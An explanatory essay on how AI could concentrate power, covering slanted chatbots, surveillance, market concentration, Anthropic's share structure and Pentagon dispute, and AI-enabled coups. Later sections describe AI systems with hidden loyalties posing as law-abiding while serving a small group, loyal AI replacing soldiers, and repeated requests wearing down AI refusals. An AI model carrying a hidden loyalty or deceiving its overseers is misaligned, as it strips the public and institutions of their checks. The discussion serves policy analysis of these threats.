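Governments can also influence chatbots' answers. Chinese rules in force since August 2023 require AI services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values", and the chatbot from the Chinese company DeepSeek refuses to discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. Propaganda can also affect chatbots that a government does not regulate, because developers train them on text from the internet. Hannah Waight and colleagues reported in 2025 that Chinese state propaganda was common in publicly available training data, and that commercial models gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Training an open model on more of this propaganda also made its answers more favourable.

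It is less clear how much a slanted chatbot changes what people believe. Jillian Fisher and colleagues had about 300 Americans discuss political questions with chatbots, some of which the researchers had slanted to the left or right. People moved towards the slanted chatbot's position, even when it went against their own party. But *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT was less effective at correcting mistaken beliefs about economics when people thought it was politically biased. Owners who are caught slanting a chatbot may therefore lose some influence, which gives them a reason to do it subtly.

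### Why the effects may be smaller in practice

Researchers paid people to take part in these experiments. Outside the experiments, few voters will spend ten minutes arguing about policy with a chatbot sent by a political party, and those who do will also hear from relatives, newspapers and the other party. In their study of the contest with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that how many people a message reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is. The difficulty of reaching people limits a campaign more than it limits the owner of a popular chatbot, because people already choose to use the chatbot.

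Opponents of a government can also use AI. During Pakistan's 2024 election campaign, the party of jailed former prime minister Imran Khan used a clone of his voice to deliver speeches. In August 2024, Venezuelan journalists used AI-generated presenters to deliver the news so that the government could not identify and arrest the people behind the reports. These examples show that AI can help people get around censorship, but they do not show that it helps them as much as it helps the police.

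The technology for persuasion may also spread more widely than the technology for surveillance. In the *Science* study, the researchers trained a program to predict which reply would be most persuasive, and used it to choose among the replies of a small model that anyone can download. This made the small model at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. An activist group might be able to copy this method, although the researchers trained the program on more than 56,000 conversations. Such a group could not, however, install cameras across a city and connect them to the national identity database.

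Even strong camera surveillance does not always prevent protest. In November 2022, crowds in several Chinese cities demonstrated against Covid restrictions, and some people called for Xi Jinping to resign. Police traced many participants afterwards, and the government lifted most of the restrictions within weeks.

### Democracies

Beraja and colleagues found no decline in electoral institutions when established democracies imported Chinese surveillance AI, and no sign that these countries bought more of it after unrest. Courts and opposition parties may have limited how police used the systems. But the first finding concerns elections, which can stay fair while people become more reluctant to join a march or criticise the police.

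No comparable study links police face recognition in democracies to the number of people who protest. Police in London publish figures on correct and incorrect alerts, but not on people who stayed away. Researchers could compare attendance at similar events before and after police introduced the cameras, but they would need reliable crowd counts. Estimates for the 2025 Budapest Pride differ by at least 50,000 people, and a modest chilling effect could easily be smaller than that.

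## How does AI concentrate power in companies, and what can competition law do?

Police forces usually buy their face-recognition software from companies, as political parties do their chatbots. If only a few companies can supply the most capable AI, those companies gain power over everyone who depends on it, including governments. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) gave an early economic account of how this could happen. They asked whether the fierce competition among AI companies at the time would last.

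### Why the largest AI companies have an advantage

A developer pays to train a model once, however many people use it. Suppose training costs $1 billion and each customer costs $20 a year to serve. With a million customers, the company must collect $1,020 from each to break even in the first year. With 100 million customers, it needs only $30 from each. A newcomer with an equally good model and few customers cannot match that price. A single model can also edit text, plan holidays and find errors in computer code, so its developer can spread the cost of training over many industries.

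Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that the computing power used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost $130 million. Spending has since risen sharply. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Josh You estimates that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. The 2026 figure presumably includes the computers that answer customers' questions as well as those that train models. If so, serving customers is expensive too, which reduces the advantage of size because large and small companies alike pay more for each customer they add.

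As the cost of competing rises, a market of a given size can support fewer companies. But the market has also grown. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on Anthropic's stock market filing, puts the company's revenue for the same quarter at $16.8 billion, 45 per cent more than in the previous quarter. Korinek and Vipra did not predict whether costs or expected profits would grow faster.

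Chips are a tighter constraint. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that Nvidia controlled 98 per cent of the market for the graphics processors that data centres use for AI in early 2024. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have been developing their own chips, but supply is still short. Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, reports a tight supply of both processors and memory in November. Demand has stayed ahead of supply even though the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*.

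When chips are scarce, they go to the companies that can pay years in advance. Morales (2026), in *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure*, reported that large technology companies had spent more than $1 trillion by July 2026 and were likely to add another $745 billion in 2026 alone. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Our World in Data, a research publisher, notes that the seven AI models with the highest estimates of training computation all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. About half of the notable models in the database, including many of the newest, have no such estimate, so other companies may belong on that list.

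User data could also help the leader, since a popular chatbot collects more conversations to learn from and may then attract more users. Korinek and Vipra thought this effect was weaker for AI models than for social networks, because a ChatGPT user gains little when others join and conversations are not the main source of a model's quality. They also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that a company with less data can catch up if each additional piece of data helps less than the one before. Owning a platform is a more reliable advantage. Google can train its models on YouTube videos and xAI on posts from X, while 79 per cent of American news sites had blocked the programs that OpenAI uses to copy web pages.

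AI companies now use their own models to write code and do research, which may give them a bigger advantage than user data does. A company with the best unreleased model can build the next one faster, and might pull further ahead each time. According to Mowshowitz, this is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it does not succeed. But if each improvement takes much more work than the last, the followers will catch up.

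Some companies own several stages of AI production. Google designs chips, runs a cloud (data centres whose computing power other companies rent), trains models and puts them into its search engine and email. Owning several stages can make products cheaper, because separate suppliers would each add a profit margin, but it can also let a company deny its rivals something they need. Korinek and Vipra warned that Microsoft, then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, could use that position to strangle OpenAI while developing competing models.

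That did not happen. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) quotes a description of the partnership in April 2026 as "transactional, not exclusive", and its data show OpenAI also selling its models through Google's cloud. OpenAI was valuable enough to find other partners, but a smaller developer might not have been.

Ordinary customers can find it harder to leave a supplier. Marciniak (2026) points out in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that an organisation adapts its data, working methods, security procedures and staff skills to one supplier's products. A benefits office that has done this for five years cannot switch just because a rival offers a better model at a lower price.

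### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares of all companies in a market. A monopoly, with a 100% share, scores 100², or 10,000. Squaring the shares gives large companies extra weight.

Suppose four AI companies have 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of a market. The index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. If the two smallest merge, the shares become 40, 30 and 30, and the index rises to 1,600 + 900 + 900 = 3,400. The increase is always twice the product of the merging companies' shares, here 2 × 20 × 10 = 400. American authorities presume under their 2023 guidelines that a merger harms competition if it adds more than 100 points and leaves the index above 1,800, but the companies can try to prove otherwise.

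The result depends on which companies count as separate. According to figures in Korinek and Vipra's paper, OpenAI had 39 per cent of the market for generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) at the end of 2023, and Microsoft had 30 per cent. But Microsoft's products ran on OpenAI's models. The two companies add 39² + 30² = 2,421 points to the index if they are counted separately, and 69² = 4,761 if they are counted as one. Neither count is obviously wrong, since Microsoft had invested billions in OpenAI and also competed with it for customers.

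The index also doesn't account for shared suppliers. If all four companies in the example rent their computers from the same cloud provider, the index for AI models is still 3,000, but that provider could shut down the whole market. Real AI companies have more choice of suppliers. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* describes Anthropic as having deliberately spread its computing across Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others. But Fortune (2026) lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft, along with Nvidia, among Anthropic's investors. Google, which competes with Anthropic, is therefore also its supplier and part-owner.

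To try to capture these connections, Cen and colleagues used software to extract business relationships from more than 13,000 public documents, then calculated the index from each company's share of relationships instead of its share of sales. On the usual scale, the whole network scores 200, while computing and hardware score 540, the highest of the areas they compared. The hardware network contains 740 companies, but its score is what about 18 equally connected companies would produce.

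These scores are a weak measure of market power, because a small partnership counts as much as a contract worth billions. The researchers expect weighting companies by revenue to show more concentration. They began their search with 36 model developers, so they know most about the companies most closely connected to those developers.

Their claim that concentration is rising is less well supported. Since the end of 2023, relationships have become more unequally divided among companies, and the best-connected tenth have gained a larger share. But the concentration index has fallen. Many small companies have joined the network, and their arrival can make it look more unequal even if the largest companies are losing share.

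### Who controls the votes inside a company?

Market share also doesn't show how many people make a company's decisions. Anthropic became a useful example when it sold shares to the public. Anthropic (2026) announced on 18 November that it had priced the shares at $83 each, with trading due to begin the next day.

The shares Anthropic is selling carry one vote each, but together they can never have more than 49.9 per cent of the vote. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single special share with the other 50.1 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). This share pays no dividends, and issuing new stock cannot dilute it. Lichtenberg (2026) calculates in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the founders could give away 98 per cent of their ordinary shares and still keep their voting power.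 Each has pledged to give away 80 per cent.

The founders' control has limits. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the board. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote their special share, its votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears if their joint company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. Amazon and Google hold shares that normally have no vote, so they cannot use their investments to outvote the founders, though they may still have influence as suppliers.

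The Trust's strength as a check is debatable. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust, and he expects the founders to largely run the company until enough of them leave. Their control could protect Anthropic's safety work from shareholders who want quicker profits, but it also leaves shareholders little power to stop the founders if they abandon that work. Customers and voters don't choose the founders or the trustees.

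*The Governance of Dual Class Firms* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, the founder of SpaceX, has about 42 per cent of the rights to the company's profits but more than 80 per cent of the votes. Such arrangements are common. According to figures Lichtenberg cites, 41 per cent of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Competition law does not forbid this, because it governs how a company treats its rivals and customers. Votes inside the company are left to company law and the stock exchanges.

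### Is competition already doing the job?

OpenAI did not pull away from its rivals after 2023, which suggests that the advantages of size are not decisive. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had produced models better than the original GPT-4, according to Korinek and Vipra. Elon Musk's xAI had a model in the top three within 17 months of its founding. When users compared answers from the two highest-ranked models, they preferred the leader's only about 55 per cent of the time. OpenAI had cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92 per cent in less than 20 months. Fortune reports that Anthropic's value grew from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $965 billion little more than a year later.

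But the successful newcomers had unusual backers. Musk could pay for xAI's computers, and Anthropic raised money from established cloud and chip companies. Their success shows only that very well-funded companies can enter the market.

Fierce competition may also be temporary. Korinek and Vipra note that many digital platforms competed at a loss for years until one or a few survived and began charging monopoly prices. AI companies could do the same, although Anthropic's adjusted operating margin of 11 per cent in the third quarter of 2026 suggests that at least one challenger can already cover its costs.

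Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are a stronger reason to doubt that AI will concentrate power in a few companies. By late 2026 the best of them trailed the best closed models by only months. A council could run one on its own computers, and no supplier could then raise the price, withdraw the model or secretly change its instructions. Companies that sell closed models also have to keep their prices reasonable if customers can get an open model that is nearly as good for the cost of running it.

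*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) argues that open models may not spread power very far if the best closed models stay ahead, or if people need a lot of capital to profit from the open ones. How much a lead of a few months matters depends on the task. A council can translate letters well enough with a model that is a few months old, but a company trying to find flaws in its software before attackers do may need the best model available. A laboratory using AI to build better AI could turn a short lead into a longer one.

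The supply of open models also depends on companies' willingness to give them away. Meta released its Llama models partly because it earned its money from advertising and had started too late to compete with the leading AI developers. Its licence excluded companies with 700 million or more monthly users, which kept the models from its largest rivals. A company with different interests might stop releasing new models, though it could not recall those that people had already downloaded.

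### From market power to political power

A company can have a large market share without much political influence. Lobbying is the most familiar way to turn one into the other. In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others put more than $100 million behind Leading the Future, a political fund that supports candidates who favour light regulation of AI. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side in February 2026. Voters are probably better off when AI companies disagree than when they all want the same law, but either way the money comes from the industry that the law would regulate. Large companies may also support rules that their smaller rivals cannot afford to follow.

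Market share matters more directly when a company controls information, as the owner of a popular chatbot does. If four chatbots have similar numbers of users, a slant in one reaches about a quarter of them, and comparing it with the other three may reveal the slant. If nearly everybody uses the same chatbot, there is nothing to compare it with. Competition between chatbots therefore protects public debate even when it doesn't affect prices.

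Public services can also come to depend on private companies. Marciniak argues that a company's decisions begin to work like those of a government when people need its service, cannot easily replace it, cannot see how the company makes decisions and have nowhere to appeal. When a cloud provider suspends a hospital's account under a private contract, for example, the decision affects the public. The four conditions rarely all hold completely, and Marciniak does not treat a company's size as wrong in itself.

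A powerful government can still resist AI companies. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the models, but gave the Defense Department six months to phase them out. The dispute also suggests that corporate power does not always threaten democracy, since the company was refusing to help a government watch its citizens. But the refusal was the company's own choice, and another supplier could have chosen differently.

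European specialists were worried about concentration well before this dispute. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, surveyed policymakers, academics, think tanks and a few people from industry in mid-2024. In one round, 55 per cent of the 22 respondents (about 12 people) named concentration of power as a risk to democratic societies, ahead of disinformation (46 per cent), algorithmic discrimination (41 per cent) and economic disruption (32 per cent). Only two of the 22 worked in industry. The result shows that informed people took the danger seriously, but not how common that view was among experts or how likely the danger is.

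### Merger control and the Digital Markets Act

Merger control lets an authority stop a company from buying a competitor. Korinek and Vipra want authorities to have stronger powers to act before a deal goes through, because a company that later has to sell the business will still know its trade secrets. The index is only a starting point for deciding whether to block a merger. In the example above, the merger of the two smallest companies adds 400 points to the index, but it might also give the market leader a stronger competitor.

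Companies can try to avoid a merger review by getting another company's staff or technology without buying the company. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, including its founders, and paid $650 million to license its technology. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority treated this as a merger but allowed it because it expected little harm to competition. In March 2025 the authority decided that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not qualify as a merger, because Microsoft had not taken control of OpenAI. Merger control also doesn't apply when a company becomes dominant by attracting more customers.

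The EU's Digital Markets Act of 2022 applies to companies that are already large. The European Commission designates them as "gatekeepers" for particular services, such as a search engine or an operating system, and they must then follow fixed rules even if no one has brought a competition case against them. For example, they may not favour their own products over rivals' in rankings or combine people's personal data across services without consent. These rules could stop a gatekeeper from using its phones or search results to push its own chatbot on users.

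Legislators agreed the Act's list of services before ChatGPT appeared. The list includes search engines, virtual assistants and cloud computing but has no category for AI models. The rules can cover a model inside a designated search engine, but they may not cover a developer that sells its model only to other businesses. Britain has a similar system. Cen and colleagues note that in October 2025 its competition authority gave Google a special status in search that extends to the AI answers in its results. Neither system would increase the supply of chips or reduce a founder's voting power.

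### Making it easier to switch

Interoperability means that products from different companies can work together. Korinek and Vipra suggest common standards for the interfaces through which business software sends requests to AI models. A benefits office could then switch models without rewriting its software. Switching would therefore be cheaper, although the office would still have to test the new model and retrain its staff.

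Common standards would do less to reduce dependence on shared suppliers. Marciniak points out that models from several companies may run on the same cloud or the same make of chip, so a customer can switch models and still depend on the same infrastructure. Data sharing can also help new competitors, but it can conflict with privacy. For example, users might reasonably object if a court ordered the leading chatbot company to share their conversations with rivals.

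### Public computers and bargaining over data

Governments could buy computing power and let universities and small companies use it, which could support independent testing at a modest cost. Researchers without computing power cannot easily check what AI companies say about their most capable models, and many leave for industry. According to figures cited by Korinek and Vipra, the share of new AI PhDs who went into industry rose from 21 per cent in 2004 to 73 per cent in 2022.

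Building a public rival to the largest companies would be very expensive. The European Chips Act of 2023 set aside €43 billion for Europe's entire chip industry, a small fraction of what Anthropic alone has committed to spend on computing. A public rival would also bring back the danger of state control.

To give the people who produce information more power, Vincent and colleagues propose that journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users pool their rights in trusted organisations, which would negotiate over payment and over how AI companies may use their material. Copying a published investigation costs almost nothing, so a journalist has trouble charging an AI company for it. A company with enough computers can gather millions of such works and keep most of the value. It would hardly miss one newspaper that refused to take part, but it might miss thousands that refused together.

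Competition law could prevent data producers from bargaining jointly, because competitors who agree on a price can look like a cartel. Vincent and colleagues therefore ask authorities to create "safe harbours", rules that define which kinds of joint bargaining are legal. Even then, producers would have limited leverage over work that AI companies had already copied, and developers could use artificial data instead. Higher data prices might also hurt small AI companies more than large ones. A bargaining organisation could reduce that risk by basing its charges on a developer's revenue and refusing to sell exclusive licences.

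## Could a small group use AI to seize or keep political power?

Competition law limits what a company may do to its rivals, but it doesn't address a president who uses AI to stay in office after losing an election, or the head of an AI company who helps him. In the past, anyone who wanted to take over a government needed many people to cooperate, and those people sometimes refused.

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The commander of the special forces later testified that Yoon had told him to drag the lawmakers out, and that he had not done it. The lawmakers voted to end martial law within three hours, and Yoon lifted it before dawn. When the Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April, it gave part of the credit to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried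 out their orders half-heartedly.

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that AI could remove this check, so that a small group, or even one person, could use it to stage a coup, including in an established democracy. They think the most likely plotters are leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials. They have in mind AI that surpasses the best human experts at skills that matter for seizing power, such as designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computer systems. They identify three risk factors: AI that obeys only an institution's leaders, AI with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities.

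### Replacing the people who could refuse

Even a dictator depends on soldiers to use force, civil servants to run the government and workers to keep the economy going. Any of them can stop cooperating, which gives them some power over him. Davidson and colleagues fear that leaders could replace these people with AI systems that are "singularly loyal", meaning they obey one person.

They worry most that if drones and robots replaced soldiers, a powerful head of state could press for the machines to put his commands above the law. AI in government offices could also help him watch his opponents, censor them and spread propaganda until he had taken over without using troops. He would then be harder to remove, because strikes would achieve little if AI could do the strikers' work, and he would no longer have to worry about his supporters changing sides.

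An unlawful order is more likely to be stopped if it needs more people to cooperate. Suppose it needs *n* people, each of whom refuses with probability 0.02, independently of the others, and one refusal is enough to stop it. The order then succeeds with probability 0.98 to the power *n*, which is about 13 per cent for 100 people, 50 per cent for 34 and 90 per cent for 5. If AI did the work of 95 of the original 100, the order would probably succeed, even though the remaining five were no more obedient than before.

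But people rarely decide independently. Rulers choose whom to send, and they prefer loyal units. Suppose half of all 100-strong units never refuse, while each member of the other units refuses with probability 0.04. The average probability of refusal is still 0.02, but an order to a randomly chosen unit now succeeds about 51 per cent of the time instead of 13 per cent. A ruler who knew which units were loyal would do better still. Soldiers also watch one another, so one refusal can lead to more, as in Granovetter's model of crowds.

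The assumption that one refusal stops the order is also optimistic. If the ruler can replace up to four people who refuse, an order to 100 people succeeds about 95 per cent of the time. A refusal matters more when the person is hard to replace at short notice, like the commander in Seoul, or when many people refuse together.

Copies of the same AI model are hardly independent at all, because they tend to respond to the same order in the same way. If the model obeys 98 per cent of the time, 100 copies may all obey an order nearly 98 per cent of the time. This similarity could also help prevent a coup, because if developers could make a model reliably refuse unlawful orders, every copy would refuse, which is more than anyone can expect of an army. Much would then depend on who decided which orders the model should refuse.

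### Hidden loyalties and exclusive access

An AI system with a hidden loyalty would appear to serve the law and the public while working for a small group, much like a spy in a ministry. If a president openly replaced soldiers with robots that obeyed only him, legislators could at least object, but they couldn't object to a loyalty they didn't know about. The same compromised model might also run thousands of systems, so it could act in far more places than a single spy.

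Government officials or foreign powers might try to create such a loyalty. Davidson and colleagues are more worried about the heads of AI companies, especially if AI has already replaced the employees who might have noticed. They are predicting what future systems could do, but on a much smaller scale, the owner of a popular chatbot can already slant its political answers without telling users.

A few people could seize power without any disloyal AI if they had exclusive access to systems that far outperform human experts at persuasion, strategy or cyberattacks. They could use these systems to gain influence step by step until they were strong enough to take over. A company's lead over its rivals would help, but access can also be very unequal inside one organisation. A company or ministry may employ thousands of people but let only a dozen use its newest system without supervision.

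A US requirement to assess military AI could miss systems that only a small group can use. Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act every year to set defence policy, and the act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems by January 2028. It defines a major system as one with at least 500 users a year in the department, and excludes systems used solely for research and testing. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, that the most powerful systems may have very few users. If only twenty officers could use a system for planning operations, the act would not require the department to assess it.

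### Practical limits on a president

A leader may not need a coup if AI lets him fully use the power the law already gives him. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, a speech at the University of Toledo, Alan Rozenshtein (2025) argues that human limitations still constrained American presidents as their power grew, and that AI eliminates those constraints. The title refers to the theory of the unitary executive, which holds that the US Constitution gives the president control of the whole executive branch.

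The executive branch has about two million civilian employees, and no president can check all their work. Officials who dislike an order can delay it, interpret it narrowly or ask for it in writing. A president's staff could use AI to check every draft decision against his wishes, or to replace some of the officials. The courts might not object, since he would be using authority they already recognise.

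Some of this would be welcome, since voters who elect a president to change a policy have reason to complain if officials quietly block the change. But officials' delays also give courts and journalists time to find out what is happening, and officials who refuse to break the law use much the same methods as those who are merely obstructive.

Police have practical limits too, and these can make bad laws easier to change. Texas banned gay sex until the Supreme Court struck down the ban in 2003, but police rarely enforced it. Gay couples could live together, and their neighbours could see that they did no harm. If the police had detected every offence, far fewer couples would have dared to live together. Perfect enforcement could therefore block reform by preventing people from learning through experience that a law is unnecessary.

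The 2025 Pride march in Budapest is a more recent example. If the Hungarian police had identified all of the roughly 250,000 marchers and fined each of them the maximum of €500, the fines would have totaled €125 million. Few people would have risked marching again, so it would have been harder to show how many people opposed the ban, which has since lost most of its legal basis.

Strict enforcement can also speed up reform, since voters may tolerate a bad law until it affects them. A ruler who wanted to keep such a law in place would therefore be wiser to detect every offence but punish only opponents. In *Superintelligence and Law* (2026), Noam Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, expects AI's capacity for enforcement both to strengthen and to undermine institutions based on the rule of law. He also warns that legal doctrine could become more centralised and brittle.

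### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US government use its AI in ways that the government insisted were lawful. The company had signed a $200 million contract with the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

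Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its chronology from a later court opinion. Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him until the 27th to accept. Anthropic refused a day before the deadline.

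The government then told its agencies to stop using Claude. Within hours, OpenAI had made its own deal with the Pentagon, according to *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement also prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force.

On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, a label for products that someone might sabotage or use for spying. Three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two legal powers.

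On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled in San Francisco that the government had acted illegally, motivated by "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising it. The Pentagon could still stop buying Claude and choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*), but it could not punish the company by ordering other agencies to cut ties with it or by forbidding military contractors to do unrelated business with it.

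On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports the majority's view that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law did not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk.

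Judge Lin's ruling remained in effect. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case it had lost, arguing that the decision gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably grant it. The full court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

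The Pentagon has a reasonable democratic objection to a company deciding which military operations its software may support, since nobody elected the company and voters can't remove Amodei as they can a president. Anthropic's best reply is that surveillance law is out of date. For example, American agencies can buy location records from data brokers without a warrant, and AI could combine such records into a detailed account of almost anyone's life. A use of AI can therefore be legal even if most legislators would have banned it had they foreseen it.

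The refusal did little to limit what the Pentagon could do, because another supplier was available. This resembles the case in the refusal calculation where the ruler can replace anyone who says no. The supply chain label may also make the next company less willing to refuse.

### The AI Guardrails Act

Congress could legislate the limits on military AI that Anthropic and the Pentagon were trying to settle by contract. On 17 March, Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic senator from Michigan, introduced the AI Guardrails Act. According to her office's *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use Around Lethal Force* (2026), the bill would prohibit the Defense Department from killing with autonomous weapons without human authorisation, and from using AI for mass surveillance of Americans or to launch nuclear weapons. Slotkin argues that the clash with Anthropic might not have happened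 if these limits had already been law, according to BGR's *This New AI Bill Would Do More Than Just Ban Surveilling Americans*.

The Pentagon says it already complies. Newswav quotes its spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying the department has no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If that is true, the Act would change little for the department. But officials can change their own policies. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that President Trump told the Pentagon in June to rewrite its directive on autonomous weapons.

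The Act's limit on weapons is also looser than it sounds. According to Responsible Statecraft, the bill would permit lethal autonomous weapons under "appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision". The existing directive uses nearly the same phrase, and Basumallik and colleagues explain that this wording doesn't require a person to control the weapon by hand. A commander can assess the situation and then deploy a weapon that operates by itself. Officials can also waive the directive's review for an urgent military need, though they must now notify Congress within 30 days.

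Slotkin said in NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI* that she expected her proposals to go into the 2027 defence bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee included limits on military AI in the draft it finished on 10 June, but Liang finds that the draft mostly follows a different bill, by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons. It would forbid letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, and would require that operators can supervise and stop autonomous weapons and that the systems record how they selected targets. The draft is less specific about domestic surveillance than Slotkin's bill.

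A stricter bill by Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democratic senator from New York, would also ban the use of AI to choose nuclear targets (Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, 2026). The House committee's version of the defence bill left more to the Pentagon, so the Senate's limits depended on negotiations between the two chambers. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December but did not say in its announcement whether the limits had survived. Outside Congress, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026).

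All of these proposals are better suited to keeping machines under human control than to stopping a small group from using them to seize power. A general planning a coup could satisfy a rule requiring human authorisation by authorising every strike himself. The *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026), from the Office of Senator Elissa Slotkin, states that the decision to launch nuclear weapons should rest "solely with the Commander in Chief". This rules out a launch by a machine but does not give a second person the power to refuse. The Act also covers only the Defense Department, so police and immigration agencies could still use AI for surveillance if other laws allowed it.

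### Rules and several suppliers

Davidson and colleagues want AI companies and governments to agree in advance on which uses of powerful AI are legitimate. They propose rules for military AI, cyber operations, AI research and general strategic work. Clear rules would help employees and officials recognise a plot early. For example, a rule might allow a minister to use AI to prepare for a debate but not to compile files on judges.

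They also recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. In June 2026, Trump ordered defence and intelligence agencies to speed up adoption of the most advanced models "from multiple vendors". The order was meant to speed up adoption, but it could also make the government less dependent on one company.

Buying AI systems from several companies makes a coup harder only if the government connects the systems so that none can do serious damage without the others. Suppose there are three suppliers, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of providing a system with a hidden loyalty to the plotters. If the plotters need all three systems, their chance of getting what they need is 0.1 per cent. If any one system is enough, their chance is about 27 per cent, compared with 10 per cent if there were a single supplier.

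### AI that follows the law

Soldiers in many countries have a duty to disobey plainly criminal orders. Developers could try to build AI systems that also refuse such orders. Kolt describes legal alignment, a field whose researchers want to design AI that complies with existing laws and respects the legal values on which legitimate institutions depend. In government, such a system might refuse to help arrest opposition legislators and might report the request to an inspector outside the chain of command.

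Deciding what is lawful can be difficult. In the Anthropic case, two federal courts reached opposite conclusions on closely related measures, and the judges on one of them were divided. A model could not have predicted which side would win. It would be more realistic to have AI refuse only flagrantly illegal orders, such as an order to cancel an election, and leave doubtful cases to the courts.

A ruler who controls the legislature can also change the law first. An AI system that simply followed the law would have helped the Hungarian police enforce the restrictions on Pride. The Pentagon demanded the standard of "any lawful use." Constitutional rights can help, but a model that used them to overrule a statute would be acting as a judge.

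Repeated requests can also defeat an AI system's refusals. If a system refuses an unlawful order nine times out of ten, and each attempt is independent, someone who can try ten times undetected has about a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A soldier who refuses remembers the order and may tell a journalist. An AI system provides a comparable check only if it keeps a record that the person giving the orders cannot delete and that someone independent reads.

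Giving AI more discretion over which instructions to follow also gives it more power. Many legislators want humans to stay in charge of AI, and they would not want software to overrule an elected president whenever it disagreed with the president's lawyers. Kolt adds that AI may help write, interpret and enforce the law, including the rules that govern AI. Letting a system decline a task is less dangerous than letting it act to stop the person who gave the order, because humans can still do the task themselves.

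### Shared access, audits and company promises

Davidson and colleagues suggest that AI companies share their most capable systems with several groups, so that nobody has exclusive access. A legislature, for example, could examine a president's plans using the same AI as the president's staff. But giving more people access to AI that can design weapons or break into computers also creates more opportunities for misuse. Companies might share systems for legal analysis or cyber defence fairly widely, but limit access to the most dangerous capabilities and require more than one person to approve their use.

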